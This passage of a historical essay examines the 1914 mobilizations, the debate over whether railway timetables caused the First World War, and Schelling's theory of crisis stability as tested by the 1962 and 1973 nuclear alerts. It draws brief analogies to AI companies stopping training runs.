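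There is no sign that the Tsar tried to call, so nobody knows whether Yanushkevich would have stayed out of reach. But the Tsar was entitled to change his mind, and two of his most senior advisers had agreed to make that harder. An AI company with the equipment to stop a training run in seconds can still face this obstacle if the person who receives the order to stop has decided not to be found.

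Some participants later gave much less reliable accounts. In *When War Broke Out*, R.C.L. reports an interview in which Sukhomlinov insisted that Russia had ordered no general mobilization before it received Germany's ultimatum. The documents and Dobrorolsky's memoir contradict him. Dobrorolsky also denies a story that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich deceived the Tsar by letting the general mobilization continue after he cancelled it.

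### "Technically impossible to stop"

News of the general mobilization reached Berlin shortly before noon on 31 July. That day the Kaiser telegraphed that the Tsar could still keep the peace by stopping his military measures. In a telegram that crossed with the Kaiser's, the Tsar wrote that it was "technically impossible to stop our military preparations", which he said Austria-Hungary's mobilization had made necessary. He gave his solemn word that his troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria-Hungary about Serbia continued.

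The Kaiser would give King George V almost the same excuse the next evening. The Tsar's claim that the mobilization could not be halted was too strong, because Russia could have telegraphed an order to halt just as it had telegraphed the order to mobilize. But a halt on the first day would have left reservists scattered between their homes, their depots and the railway stations, and the staff had no plan for sorting them out.

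Germany's ultimatum left Berlin that afternoon, and Pourtalès delivered it at midnight. Russia had twelve hours to stop "every measure of war against us and against Austria-Hungary" and to confirm that it had done so. Otherwise Germany would mobilize. The German Foreign Office also published the telegram it sent to its ambassador in Paris at the same time, which adds that mobilization "inevitably implies war". The telegram to St Petersburg lacks that statement, although Pourtalès had received instructions to include it in an earlier warning, on 26 July.

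Germany's ultimatum gave Russia twelve hours, which was long enough to send an order to stop. The greater difficulty was that Russia would have had to stop alone. The ultimatum covered Russian measures against Austria-Hungary, which was already at war with Serbia and had shelled Belgrade. Germany did not offer to stop Austria-Hungary's mobilization or to undo its own preparations, begun that day.

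### The price in days

The Tsar's first cancellation delayed the first day of Russia's general mobilization by one day, from 30 to 31 July. This was about as short a delay as a halt could cause, because the staff still had every man and train where the timetable required them to be.

A halt at noon on 1 August, when the ultimatum ran out, would have set Russia back further, because the general order had by then been out for about 42 hours. If Russia had frozen everything in place, it would have lost as many days as the freeze lasted, plus some time to restart. Sending the reservists home would have undone nearly two days' work and taken further time to return the men to their starting points. Churchill, who ran the British navy in 1914, estimated that each day spent dispersing a fleet took about another day to reverse. An army is harder to gather than a fleet, but by that rule a full stand-down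 might have put Russia three or four days behind, not counting the length of any talks.

This is a rough estimate, and disorder on the railways could have made the delay longer. Russia was also already slower than Germany, and its recent army reforms had aimed partly to reduce a German head start of three weeks. A few more days would have hurt, especially since France was counting on Russia to attack early, but they would not obviously have lost Russia the war. The staff feared that Germany would use those days to attack. In that sense the obstacle was strategic, and it would have been smaller if Russia could have seen whether Germany was holding back too.

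Austria-Hungary's plan shows that an army could prepare for a late change of direction. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had separate plans for a war in the Balkans and a war that included Russia. Austria-Forum's *The First World War* reports that he expected to be able to stop or reroute his troop trains until the fifth day of mobilization without losing much time. He made that claim in advance, so it does not prove that the switch would have gone smoothly.

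### Restraint that nobody could see

At 3 p.m. on 29 July, Yanushkevich gave the German military attaché his word of honor that Russia had not yet called up a single man or horse. He offered to put this in writing and added that the Tsar wanted no mobilization on the German frontier. According to Dobrorolsky's timetable, Yanushkevich had handed over the signed order for general mobilization that same morning. The order had not gone out, so his statement about men and horses may have been literally true, but it was misleading.

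The attaché did not believe him, because he had many reports of reservists joining up in Warsaw and Vilna. Some of those reports may have been accurate even without an order from the capital. Yanushkevich had sent Warsaw advance notice that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization. Frantz thinks other districts received it too, and that this explains why General Scheidemann at Grodno mobilized his army corps on 30 July, before the second order went out. Local commanders who expected war were preparing early, and to outsiders this looked like a secret mobilization.

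Foreign diplomats in the capital could not tell the difference either. At seven that evening the Bavarian envoy telegraphed home that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary and, according to the German embassy, also making preparations towards the German frontier. He added that Sazonov repeatedly denied any warlike intention (Dirr, *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*, 1925).

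A few hours later the Tsar really did hold back, but Berlin had no way of knowing. In his telegram of 1:20 in the morning on 30 July, he thanked the Kaiser for his quick answer and asked him to put strong pressure on Austria-Hungary. He did not mention the general mobilization he had just cancelled, perhaps because he would have had to admit that he had ordered it. He wrote that the military measures now in force "were decided five days ago", meaning that they were defensive and not new. The Kaiser concluded that Russia had been secretly mobilizing for five days while he was trying to mediate, and wrote in the margin that the Tsar had tricked him.

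An AI company that quietly cancelled a dangerous training run could have the same trouble. Its data centers would still be running for customers, and a competitor watching them might see no change.

Russia could not check on Germany either. The ultimatum said that Germany had so far made no preparations for mobilization, but German commanders had been preparing for days, and reports of this had helped Sazonov persuade the Tsar. In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg argues that Germany was reacting to Russian moves and that Russia and France hid what they were doing. Copeland replies in the same exchange that the order of the mobilizations matters little, because Germany preferred a war to any settlement. If Copeland is right, better information about Russia would not have stopped Berlin, though better information about Germany might still have shown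 the Tsar Germany's intentions.

On 1 August the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that he understood why Germany had to mobilize, but asked for the same guarantee he had given the Kaiser, "that these measures do not mean war". He seems to have thought that both armies could assemble and wait while the talks went on. The Kaiser answered that he could not discuss this until Russia accepted the ultimatum. He could hardly have given the guarantee anyway, because his army planned to enter Luxembourg the next morning.

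## Did the timetables cause the war? The historians' dispute

Both emperors gave technical reasons for refusing to stop. The Tsar told the Kaiser on 31 July that Russia could not halt its preparations, and a day later the Kaiser told George V much the same about Germany's mobilization. Taylor more or less accepted these reasons in his timetable thesis. Most historians no longer accept them, but they disagree about how far the plans limited either man's choices.

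The dispute began as a quarrel over blame. A clause in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 held Germany and its allies responsible for the damage of the war, and the German Foreign Office set up a section to attack it. The section published more than forty volumes of documents but left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing marginal notes, according to 1914-1918-Online. By the 1930s many historians had come to blame impersonal forces instead, a consensus Mombauer describes in *Guilt or Responsibility?*, a review of a century of this debate. Britain's wartime prime minister, David Lloyd George, wrote in 1933 that Europe had "slithered over the brink". Taylor's argument about railway timetables fitted easily into this view, because it explained the war without any government having wanted one.

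### The case for the timetables

Taylor wrote in his 1963 illustrated history of the war that it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He developed this thesis in *War by Time-Table* six years later. Since nobody could write a new railway schedule during a crisis, a government had to use whatever plan it already had. Each general staff also believed that the side which assembled its forces first would have a great advantage, so one country's mobilization pushed its neighbours to begin theirs.

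Only Germany's plan led straight into an attack, and Taylor blamed the outbreak of war above all on that plan, the Schlieffen Plan. His thesis is therefore narrower than its slogan suggests. It holds that Germany's plan turned mobilization into war, and that the other countries' timetables mattered mainly because they triggered it.

Tuchman told a similar story with more drama. In her account the heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

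More cautious scholars have also blamed the plans. Albertini, whose three-volume study appeared during the Second World War, assigned the "final, definite responsibility" to the German planners because their mobilization plans ensured war. He also thought that Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, had misunderstood how mobilization worked. Ritter saw the Schlieffen Plan as a victory of technical military thinking over politics. He also wanted to separate Hitler from Germany's older conservative traditions, and a story in which soldiers overwhelmed moderate politicians helped him do that.

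The missing German and Russian plans and Bethmann's late discovery of the attack on Liège are good evidence for parts of the thesis. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, add that five of the six major powers began the war along the main lines of their plans. But that would be equally true if their governments had wanted to fight.

Taylor had also explained the war differently in earlier books. In one, written in 1944, he argued that German elites had come to see war as a way out of their troubles at home. In *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* he blamed the incompetence of the Kaiser and Bethmann and the ambitions of the German generals. Historians had known about the mobilization plans since the 1920s, so the plans alone can hardly account for his change of mind.

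### The case that German leaders chose war

The historian Fritz Fischer reopened the question of German responsibility in 1961 with a book on Germany's war aims. In *War of Illusions*, published in the same year as *War by Time-Table*, he argued that German leaders had in effect decided on war in December 1912, at a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs, and then waited for a suitable occasion.

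Fischer argues that Germany's leaders used the timetable as a tool in July 1914. In his account, the generals wanted to begin as soon as possible, but Bethmann made them wait until Russia had ordered general mobilization, so that German workers would believe they were defending their country and Britain might stay out. Fischer considers the Russian order a pretext and thinks Germany would have gone to war without it.

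German leaders cared about how the war would look. On 1 August Admiral Georg von Müller, a member of the Kaiser's circle, wrote in his diary that the government had "succeeded very well in making us appear as the attacked". The day before, a visitor to the War Ministry in Berlin had seen "beaming faces everywhere". Officers who reacted this way are unlikely to have felt trapped by a railway schedule.

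Almost all historians eventually gave up the claim about 1912. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having made it, although he had called the relevant chapter "The Postponed War". Germany's preparations after the meeting were modest. Even in 1914 it spent only about 3.5 percent of its national income on the military, according to Niall Ferguson.

In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg raises a different objection, that much of Fischer's evidence has a French counterpart. On 30 July the Russian military attaché in Paris noticed "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff. General Édouard de Castelnau, one of its most senior officers, wrote that day that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst possible outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation.

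Stephen Schuker replies in the same forum that happy generals mattered less in France and Russia, where the army had little political power. Dale Copeland argues that Germany was responsible for the war, without claiming that it had planned the war long in advance. He compares the governments' preferences and concludes that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. He argues that France and Russia preferred peace or a negotiated settlement, and mobilized because they thought a German attack was only days away.

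Bethmann's words partly support Copeland. He later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war (one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later). He said the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years.

Jarausch (1969) takes a position between Fischer's and Taylor's. *The Illusion of Limited War* uses the diary of Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, to argue that the chancellor took a "calculated risk". Bethmann wanted Austria-Hungary to win a local war in the Balkans, and he accepted the danger of a continental war because the crisis might split Russia from France and Britain. Russia's general mobilization helped ruin the gamble. On this reading, Bethmann chose the risk freely but had much less freedom once it went wrong.

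### Whether the statesmen lost control

Trachtenberg had challenged the timetable thesis in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91). The war could have been accidental in the way Taylor described only if political leaders did not know that mobilization would bring war or could no longer prevent it. Trachtenberg thinks they knew and remained in control.

Russia's leaders knew long before 1914 that mobilizing could mean war. When France and Russia negotiated their alliance in 1892, the French general Raoul de Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilize was to declare war, and the Tsar said he understood it that way too. In November 1912, Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, pressed for military measures during a Balkan crisis. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister, objected that they might well lead to war. According to Kokovtsov's memoirs, Sukhomlinov answered that war was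 unavoidable anyway.

Russia's conduct in July 1914 also suggests that its leaders knew the danger. They tried to keep their first preparations secret, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought them harmless. A Russian military paper from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to quiet an enemy's fears while the army got ready. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to continue their preparations while announcing that they were slowing them for the sake of peace.

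On 29 July the German chief of staff, Moltke, sent Bethmann a memorandum, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), explaining how a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia would draw in Germany and then France. He expected this wider war to ruin the civilization of most of Europe for decades, but he still wanted Germany to act quickly because the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us".

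Trachtenberg's case for political control rests on what happened over the next two days. Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, believing that Russia was bluffing. He changed course when he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered partial mobilization. At about three the next morning he telegraphed Vienna that Germany must refuse to let Austria-Hungary drag it into "a world conflagration", and demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated settlement.

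Britain's position was changing too. On 29 July Grey, the foreign secretary, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, but said mediation could still get Austria-Hungary satisfaction from Serbia. By 31 July he was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they rejected a reasonable German proposal.

The German generals spent these days asking for permission to declare an "imminent danger of war". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg refused until Berlin confirmed Russia's general mobilization around noon on 31 July. If the timetable had determined events, he could hardly have held the army back while Russia prepared. In Russia, Sazonov and the Tsar chose general mobilization because they expected war.

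In his later essay Trachtenberg concedes more to Taylor than this might suggest. He accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut off a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he points out that Russia's military measures had started that process, since Bethmann looked for a compromise only when he realized that Russia was serious. A historian therefore cannot assume that the negotiations would have happened without the mobilizations. The same preparations could frighten an opponent into compromising or persuade him to fight at once.

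Trachtenberg's evidence shows that leaders understood the general danger, but it is less convincing on whether they understood the details, which mattered a great deal by the end of the week. Jagow, the German foreign secretary, said on 27 July that Germany would tolerate a Russian mobilization in the south. On 1 August the Tsar was still asking for a guarantee that mobilization did not mean war. Bethmann knew that mobilizing would probably lead to fighting. But for most of the crisis he did not know that the plan required an attack on Liège within days, so he could not judge how much time for diplomacy he was giving up.

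Time was short partly for reasons unrelated to trains. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next morning, while mediation proposals were still pending. Albertini thought Grey's last offers were wise but came six or seven days too late.

### What rigid plans can explain

Leaders can stay in control and still have very few options. Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, argues along roughly these lines that military plans have some role, though a limited one, in causing war. A routine here is a procedure that an organization has prepared and practised, and cannot easily replace at short notice. Rigid routines can do harm just by leaving no steps between doing nothing and doing everything, even if they don't force a government into a war it does not want.

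Several intermediate steps might have helped in 1914. Russia could have threatened Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany if its staff had prepared a partial mobilization. Germany could have mobilized and waited. On 28 July the Kaiser suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and negotiate from there. But the Austrians had no plan for taking the city and stopping, and their army needed about two more weeks before it could invade. An AI company that has prepared only to train at full speed or shut everything down could leave its executives with a similarly poor choice.

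This argument is compatible with most of Trachtenberg's. A minister may understand each decision and make it deliberately, and still choose general mobilization because his staff has no workable plan for a smaller one. The two scholars differ mainly over how much the lack of smaller options mattered. In a later study of the crisis, Levy concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and their problems at home. He found that the leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre, and that it shrank as the crisis went on.

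The German historian Gerd Krumeich takes a similar view of Berlin. According to Mombauer, he thinks the Schlieffen Plan's strict timetable left the politicians very little room to negotiate, or even to back up negotiations with military threats. In *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, Herwig questions the image of a machine running by itself and argues that small groups of men in each capital decided on war deliberately and for practical political reasons.

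Levy's argument is the most useful of these for judging whether someone could have halted. It explains why Bethmann managed to hold back the generals for two days but the Kaiser failed to send the army east. The generals could wait under their existing plan, but they had no plan for the move the Kaiser wanted.

### Why the plans called for attack

A plan can be rigid without being aggressive. France and Russia could assemble their armies and wait, so historians need to explain why the German plan had to open with an assault and why every general staff was so afraid of losing time.

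Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames the war on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing rifles had made defence much stronger, as the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but European officers mostly concluded the opposite. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better rifles help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

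The subtraction is right, but the ratio of bullets is still two to one. Foch also left out that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers have to cross open ground, where faster fire kills more of them.

Van Evera argues that such beliefs made the timetable dangerous. He distinguishes a preventive war from a preemptive one, in which a state moves first because it expects to gain by doing so, or to lose if its enemy does. A state's temptation to preempt depends on how secretly it can mobilize or attack, how far the surprise would change the balance of forces, and how much territory it could then take or hold. A few days' lead is worth little when defence is strong, because the state can take or hold little territory with it, but the same lead may seem decisive to generals who believe that attack is easy.

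The political scientist Jack Snyder, writing in the same issue of *International Security*, attributed the belief to the armies themselves. Offensive plans gave general staffs more prestige and independence, and let them decide where the fighting would begin instead of waiting for the enemy. Where civilians did not check the plans closely, the staffs' preference for attack could become doctrine.

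Scott Sagan objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. If Germany attacked France with its full force, a Russian army that stayed behind its own border would not help the French. Likewise, Germany could not save Austria-Hungary from Russia by staying in its fortresses. Purely defensive plans might have made Europe more stable, but in Sagan's view they would have made its alliances much less useful.

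Sagan explains the Russian plan well but has more trouble with the German one. The obvious way to help Austria-Hungary was to attack Russia, but Germany sent seven of its eight armies west. The General Staff could answer that it had to defeat France before it could help anyone. That answer depends on the belief that Germany could defeat France quickly, which returns the dispute to Van Evera's argument.

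Keir Lieber challenged this belief in *The New History of World War I* (2007), using German military records that became available after the Cold War. He argues that German leaders did not expect a short, easy war, and went ahead knowing the risks. Research by the historian Stig Förster, which Trachtenberg also uses, supports this view. In 1905 Moltke predicted a "long and tedious struggle" against France alone that would exhaust Germany even if it won. In some studies, the General Staff considered it impossible to surround and destroy the French army as the plan required. In May 1914 Conrad, Moltke's Austrian counterpart, asked him what he would do if the attack in the west failed. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could.

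This weakens the idea that Germany went to war because its leaders imagined an easy victory. But other Germans were more hopeful, and Bethmann spoke of a "brief storm". Germany also made few economic preparations for a long war, which is odd if its leaders expected one. Lieber's evidence is about how long the Germans thought the war would last, but a general who expects to fight for two years may still be eager to win the first battles. Van Evera's argument requires only that the Germans thought attacking first would improve their chances, and the plan for Liège suggests that they did.

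Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, point out that scholars have often formed their ideas about war by studying 1914 and then tested those ideas on 1914. Van Evera and Snyder were also writing during a tense period of the Cold War, with nuclear planning in mind. Their theory explains much of the July crisis, but the crisis can give it only limited independent support.

### What a day was worth

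The estimated disadvantage of waiting depended on whether the other side kept mobilizing. Germany expected to be ready about three weeks before Russia, and the whole western campaign had to fit inside that lead. If Germany waited while Russia carried on, it would lose about a tenth of its lead in two days and a third in a week. If both sides waited, the lead would hardly change.

The German generals thought that Russia was continuing to prepare for war. In the 1970s Ulrich Trumpener showed that they had better information about Russia's early preparations than historians had realized, which makes their demands look more reasonable and less like simple eagerness for war. Krumeich agrees that every day Russia spent assembling troops was a day lost for the German plan.

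The events suggest that a delay of one or two days was tolerable. Bethmann's delay did not wreck the German deployment. The Tsar's hesitation delayed Russia's general mobilization by only a day, and the German advance through Belgium went ahead although the last forts at Liège held out until 16 August. Nobody could have known this in July. The staffs were probably right that each day's delay did some harm, but wrong to treat the first day's delay as a disaster.

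The shortage of time was partly a result of human choices. Engines and bridges limited how many trains could run, but general staffs and governments chose how many plans to keep and whether a plan began with an invasion. Germany and France offer the clearest comparison. Mombauer notes that planners in both countries saw a march through Belgium as the way to a quick victory. The French government ordered its generals to drop the idea for diplomatic reasons. Germany's political leaders raised no objection, and the German army marched. The two armies faced much the same military problem but differed in what their governments allowed them to plan.

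The National Interest's *The Great War* puts the Schlieffen Plan first in a list of bad judgments that led to the war and includes Russia's "premature" general mobilization in the same list. The plan was nearly impossible to change by August 1914, but only because people had made it that way in peacetime.

### What most historians now accept

Few historians still think that Europe drifted into an unavoidable war. Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a round table of historians, discusses the recent view that the war was improbable because the powers had already managed several Balkan crises without a general war. Mombauer finds wide agreement that the decisions of particular people mattered more than alliances or arms races, and that war could have been avoided even after the assassination. Gordon Martel, for instance, calls those decisions "rational, carefully calculated".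 Historians also largely agree that nobody in power wanted a war as large as the one that followed.

This rules out the strong form of the timetable thesis, but not a weaker version in which the plans shortened the time for diplomacy and removed some of the safer options. Levy and Krumeich both hold something like the weaker version, and Trachtenberg's later essay comes fairly close to it.

Historians still dispute how to divide responsibility for the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads it among all the powers and asks how the war came about rather than who was guilty. Clark gives great weight to Russia's preparations from 24 July and describes Germany as "an island of relative calm" in military terms for most of the crisis. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) is harder on Vienna and Berlin, whose conduct he calls reckless. William Mulligan, who compares the two books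 for 1914-1918-Online, thinks they have more in common than their verdicts suggest. Both describe many separate decisions that often had results their makers did not intend.

Historians disagree most sharply about the Russian mobilization. McMeekin calls the partial mobilization a trick, while Krumeich sees it as armed diplomacy, meant to leave room for talks. Keith Neilson argues that a country preparing to defend itself has not attacked first, and that war still required Germany to attack France. Mulligan, on the other hand, thinks it significant that Russia's own ambassador in London believed partial mobilization made war inevitable.

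Historians also disagree about what would have happened if Russia had not mobilized. Fischer thought Germany would have gone to war anyway. Herfried Münkler, in his 2013 history of the war, thinks there would have been only a third Balkan war, which Austria-Hungary would probably have won.

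## Nuclear alerts and the theory of crisis stability

In the late 1950s American strategists began using the July crisis to think about nuclear war, and most of them accepted something like the timetable thesis. Bombers could reach the Soviet Union in hours, and missiles would soon do it in about thirty minutes. The strategists feared that two governments might again prepare for war out of fear of each other and then be unable to stop. They wanted crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking or moving first when it fears the other may.

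### What Schelling took from 1914

The economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to develop the idea. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long passages from his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling compared the mobilizations of 1914 to rush hour at Grand Central, which any slowdown would throw into confusion. He thought stopping was also dangerous, because a country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to start one, so enemies who saw those steps could not tell which it intended.

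Schelling saw the same problem in bombers. If a warning comes, they have to take off or risk destruction on the ground. Once in the air they should head for their targets, because circling wastes fuel. If the alarm is false and they go home, they land with empty tanks and tired crews, and for some hours the country is less ready for war than if they had never left. A government that knows this may feel pushed to attack while its bombers are still in the air. The Russian General Staff had similarly feared that a partial mobilization in 1914 would leave Russia less ready for a general war.

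Some early missiles had this weakness too, because their crews could not keep them fuelled for long. Schelling also applied the argument to civil defence. Families can stay in shelters for only a few weeks, so a government that sends them there has started to use up its readiness.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a distorted version of July 1914, and finds little evidence that accidents or arms races have caused modern wars. Gavin's earlier essay, *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, points out that Europe got through four dangerous crises between 1905 and 1913 without a general war, even though the great powers already had their railways. These are good reasons not to treat 1914 as proof of the theory. But Schelling also made his case as a game, which can be checked without knowing anything about 1914.

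### The game of reciprocal fear

A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling analyzed this problem for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

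He gave each outcome a value. These are the values for one country, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Country strikes** | 0.5 | 0 |

Both do best if both wait. Suppose the country thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*. Waiting is worth 1 × (1 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p*, or 1 − 1.5*p*. Striking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the country should wait if it thinks an attack is less likely than that and strike if it thinks an attack is more likely, even though it would much prefer peace.

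The tipping point depends on how much a country gains by striking first. If striking alone is worth *h* and being struck is worth −*h*, the country should strike once *p*, its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike, exceeds 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.9, an estimate just over 10 percent is enough. Many European officers before 1914 believed that attacking gave an advantage, which amounted to assuming a high *h*.

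Schelling found that fear does not build on itself between two rational players who know the basic risks, though he had expected each side to grow more likely to attack because the other was afraid. If each has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness, both still choose to wait and the risk stays at 20 percent. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other decides to strike, the first side foresees this, and both attack, so the risk jumps straight to certainty.

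He could produce a gradual spiral only by changing how the players behaved. In a second model, frightened people become more likely to shoot without calculating anything, and each one's fear makes the other more afraid. This model may describe a real crisis better, but its spiral depends on people losing their composure.

### Crisis stability and arms races

Arms-race stability means that neither side has much reason to build more weapons. It can conflict with crisis stability, and Schelling noted that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual answer on disarmament.

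His example was a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate after an attack. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, its enemy needs about 200 to bring the survivors down to 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs two shots at each, or 800. If it has 800, the enemy needs three shots at each, or 2,400. A treaty that held both sides to 200 missiles would leave each able to disarm the other, while a limit of 800 would leave each with only a third of the missiles needed for a successful first strike. The larger forces are safer in a crisis, but they cost more, and a suspicious enemy might start building towards 2,400.

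Some recent proposals for deterring a rival's AI project borrow the vocabulary of crisis stability. As with nuclear weapons, an agreement that slows the AI race does not necessarily make either side less afraid of a sudden move by the other.

### Alerts as mobilizations

Countries with nuclear weapons keep much of their force ready in peacetime and do not need to call up millions of men before fighting. Their closest equivalent to mobilization is an alert. American forces use a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in ordinary times to 1 for war.

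Paul Bracken, a political scientist, compared nuclear alerts to the mobilizations of 1914 in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). In peacetime, he argued, the armed forces work mainly to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. During an alert they work harder to make sure the weapons will fire if the order comes. They load aircraft and spread them out, and may give more authority to local commanders. Each side's radars and spies also watch the other side, so one alert can set off another. A president who raises the alert by one step may know very little about the thousands of things officers will do as a result.

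In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used declassified records to test how safe American nuclear alerts were. He found far more close calls than the public had known about, including several during the Cuban missile crisis.

### October 1962

President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times and sent 183 older B-47s to 33 airfields, some of them civilian. Its commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to his crews over an uncoded channel that the Soviets could hear.

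Nearly all of this could be undone. The B-52s flew in relays, with a fresh bomber and crew replacing each one that went home. That solved most of the recall problem Schelling described, but it used a lot of fuel and wore out the crews. The command stayed at DEFCON 2 for more than three weeks and then stood down.

The worst moments came when the alert put people and equipment in unfamiliar situations. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they assumed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and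 flashing his lights.

The next day, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fired an Atlas missile across the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis, and nobody had thought to cancel it, although other missiles at the base now carried nuclear warheads. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have taken it for an attack.

On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to bring it home carried nuclear missiles because of the alert. That day, American ships in the Atlantic also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. According to some of the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and other officers, among them Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.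 Their accounts differ on how close he came to using it.

Kennedy had recently read Tuchman's *The Guns of August*. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), his brother Robert recalled him describing how the governments of 1914 had blundered into war. The president said he would not follow a course that let somebody write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. He chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike to give the Soviets time to think. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back.

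The National Interest calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but says it had considerable value in the Cuban missile crisis. That seems fair, though nobody can say how much The Guns of August changed. Kennedy was already suspicious of military advice after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and he would have feared hydrogen bombs without reading the book. It gave him a way to explain his caution to his advisers.

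The crisis was also a milder test than it might have been. Schelling noted that the Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert of its own, perhaps on purpose. Bracken's worst case, in which each side's alert keeps prompting the other to raise its own, did not occur.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. A ceasefire on 22 October broke down almost at once, and Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army. On the evening of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Richard Nixon a letter proposing that the Soviet Union and the United States both send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone if Nixon refused.

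Nixon had gone to bed, and by most accounts nobody woke him. The secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, met a handful of officials at the White House, and shortly before midnight American forces worldwide received an order to go to DEFCON 3. The 82nd Airborne Division prepared to leave, B-52s flew home from Guam, and more aircraft carriers moved towards the eastern Mediterranean. Kissinger wanted the Soviets to notice the alert and hoped to keep it out of the press, but the news was out by morning.

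The alert was easy to end, with no called-up reservists to send home. On 25 October the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force without troops from either superpower, and most American units began returning to normal within a day or so.

Even so, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer realized what had happened and called them back.

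The fleets in the Mediterranean were probably in more danger. The Soviet Union had more than ninety ships there and the United States about sixty, many within missile range of each other. The side that fired first might cripple the other's fleet in minutes, so *h* was high. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, later wrote that he doubted its ships had been in a tenser position since the Second World War.

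Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, recalled in a 1995 memoir that the leaders could not understand why Brezhnev's letter had led to a nuclear alert. Several wanted to mobilize in response, but Brezhnev preferred to ignore the alert. If Israelyan is right, the crisis stayed under control largely because Moscow declined to respond in kind. His account also casts doubt on the claim that the alert stopped a Soviet intervention, because he did not think Moscow had decided to intervene.

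Kissinger had used the alert as a threat, a tactic Schelling had also written about. Schelling thought a crisis raises the chance of a war nobody orders, and that a rival may back down to reduce that chance. In July 1961 Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk. Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with Schelling's work on stability, because in the memo Schelling proposed exploiting the same dangers he tried to remove in that work.

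Anyone who wants to make crises safer faces a real conflict. Jervis writes, in a forum with colleagues, that bargaining theorists saw the danger of war as the only thing that would make states compromise. Schelling thought a show of force that involved no sacrifice or risk would impress nobody. A government may therefore want to keep some of the danger in its alerts.

### How often fear of attack has started a war

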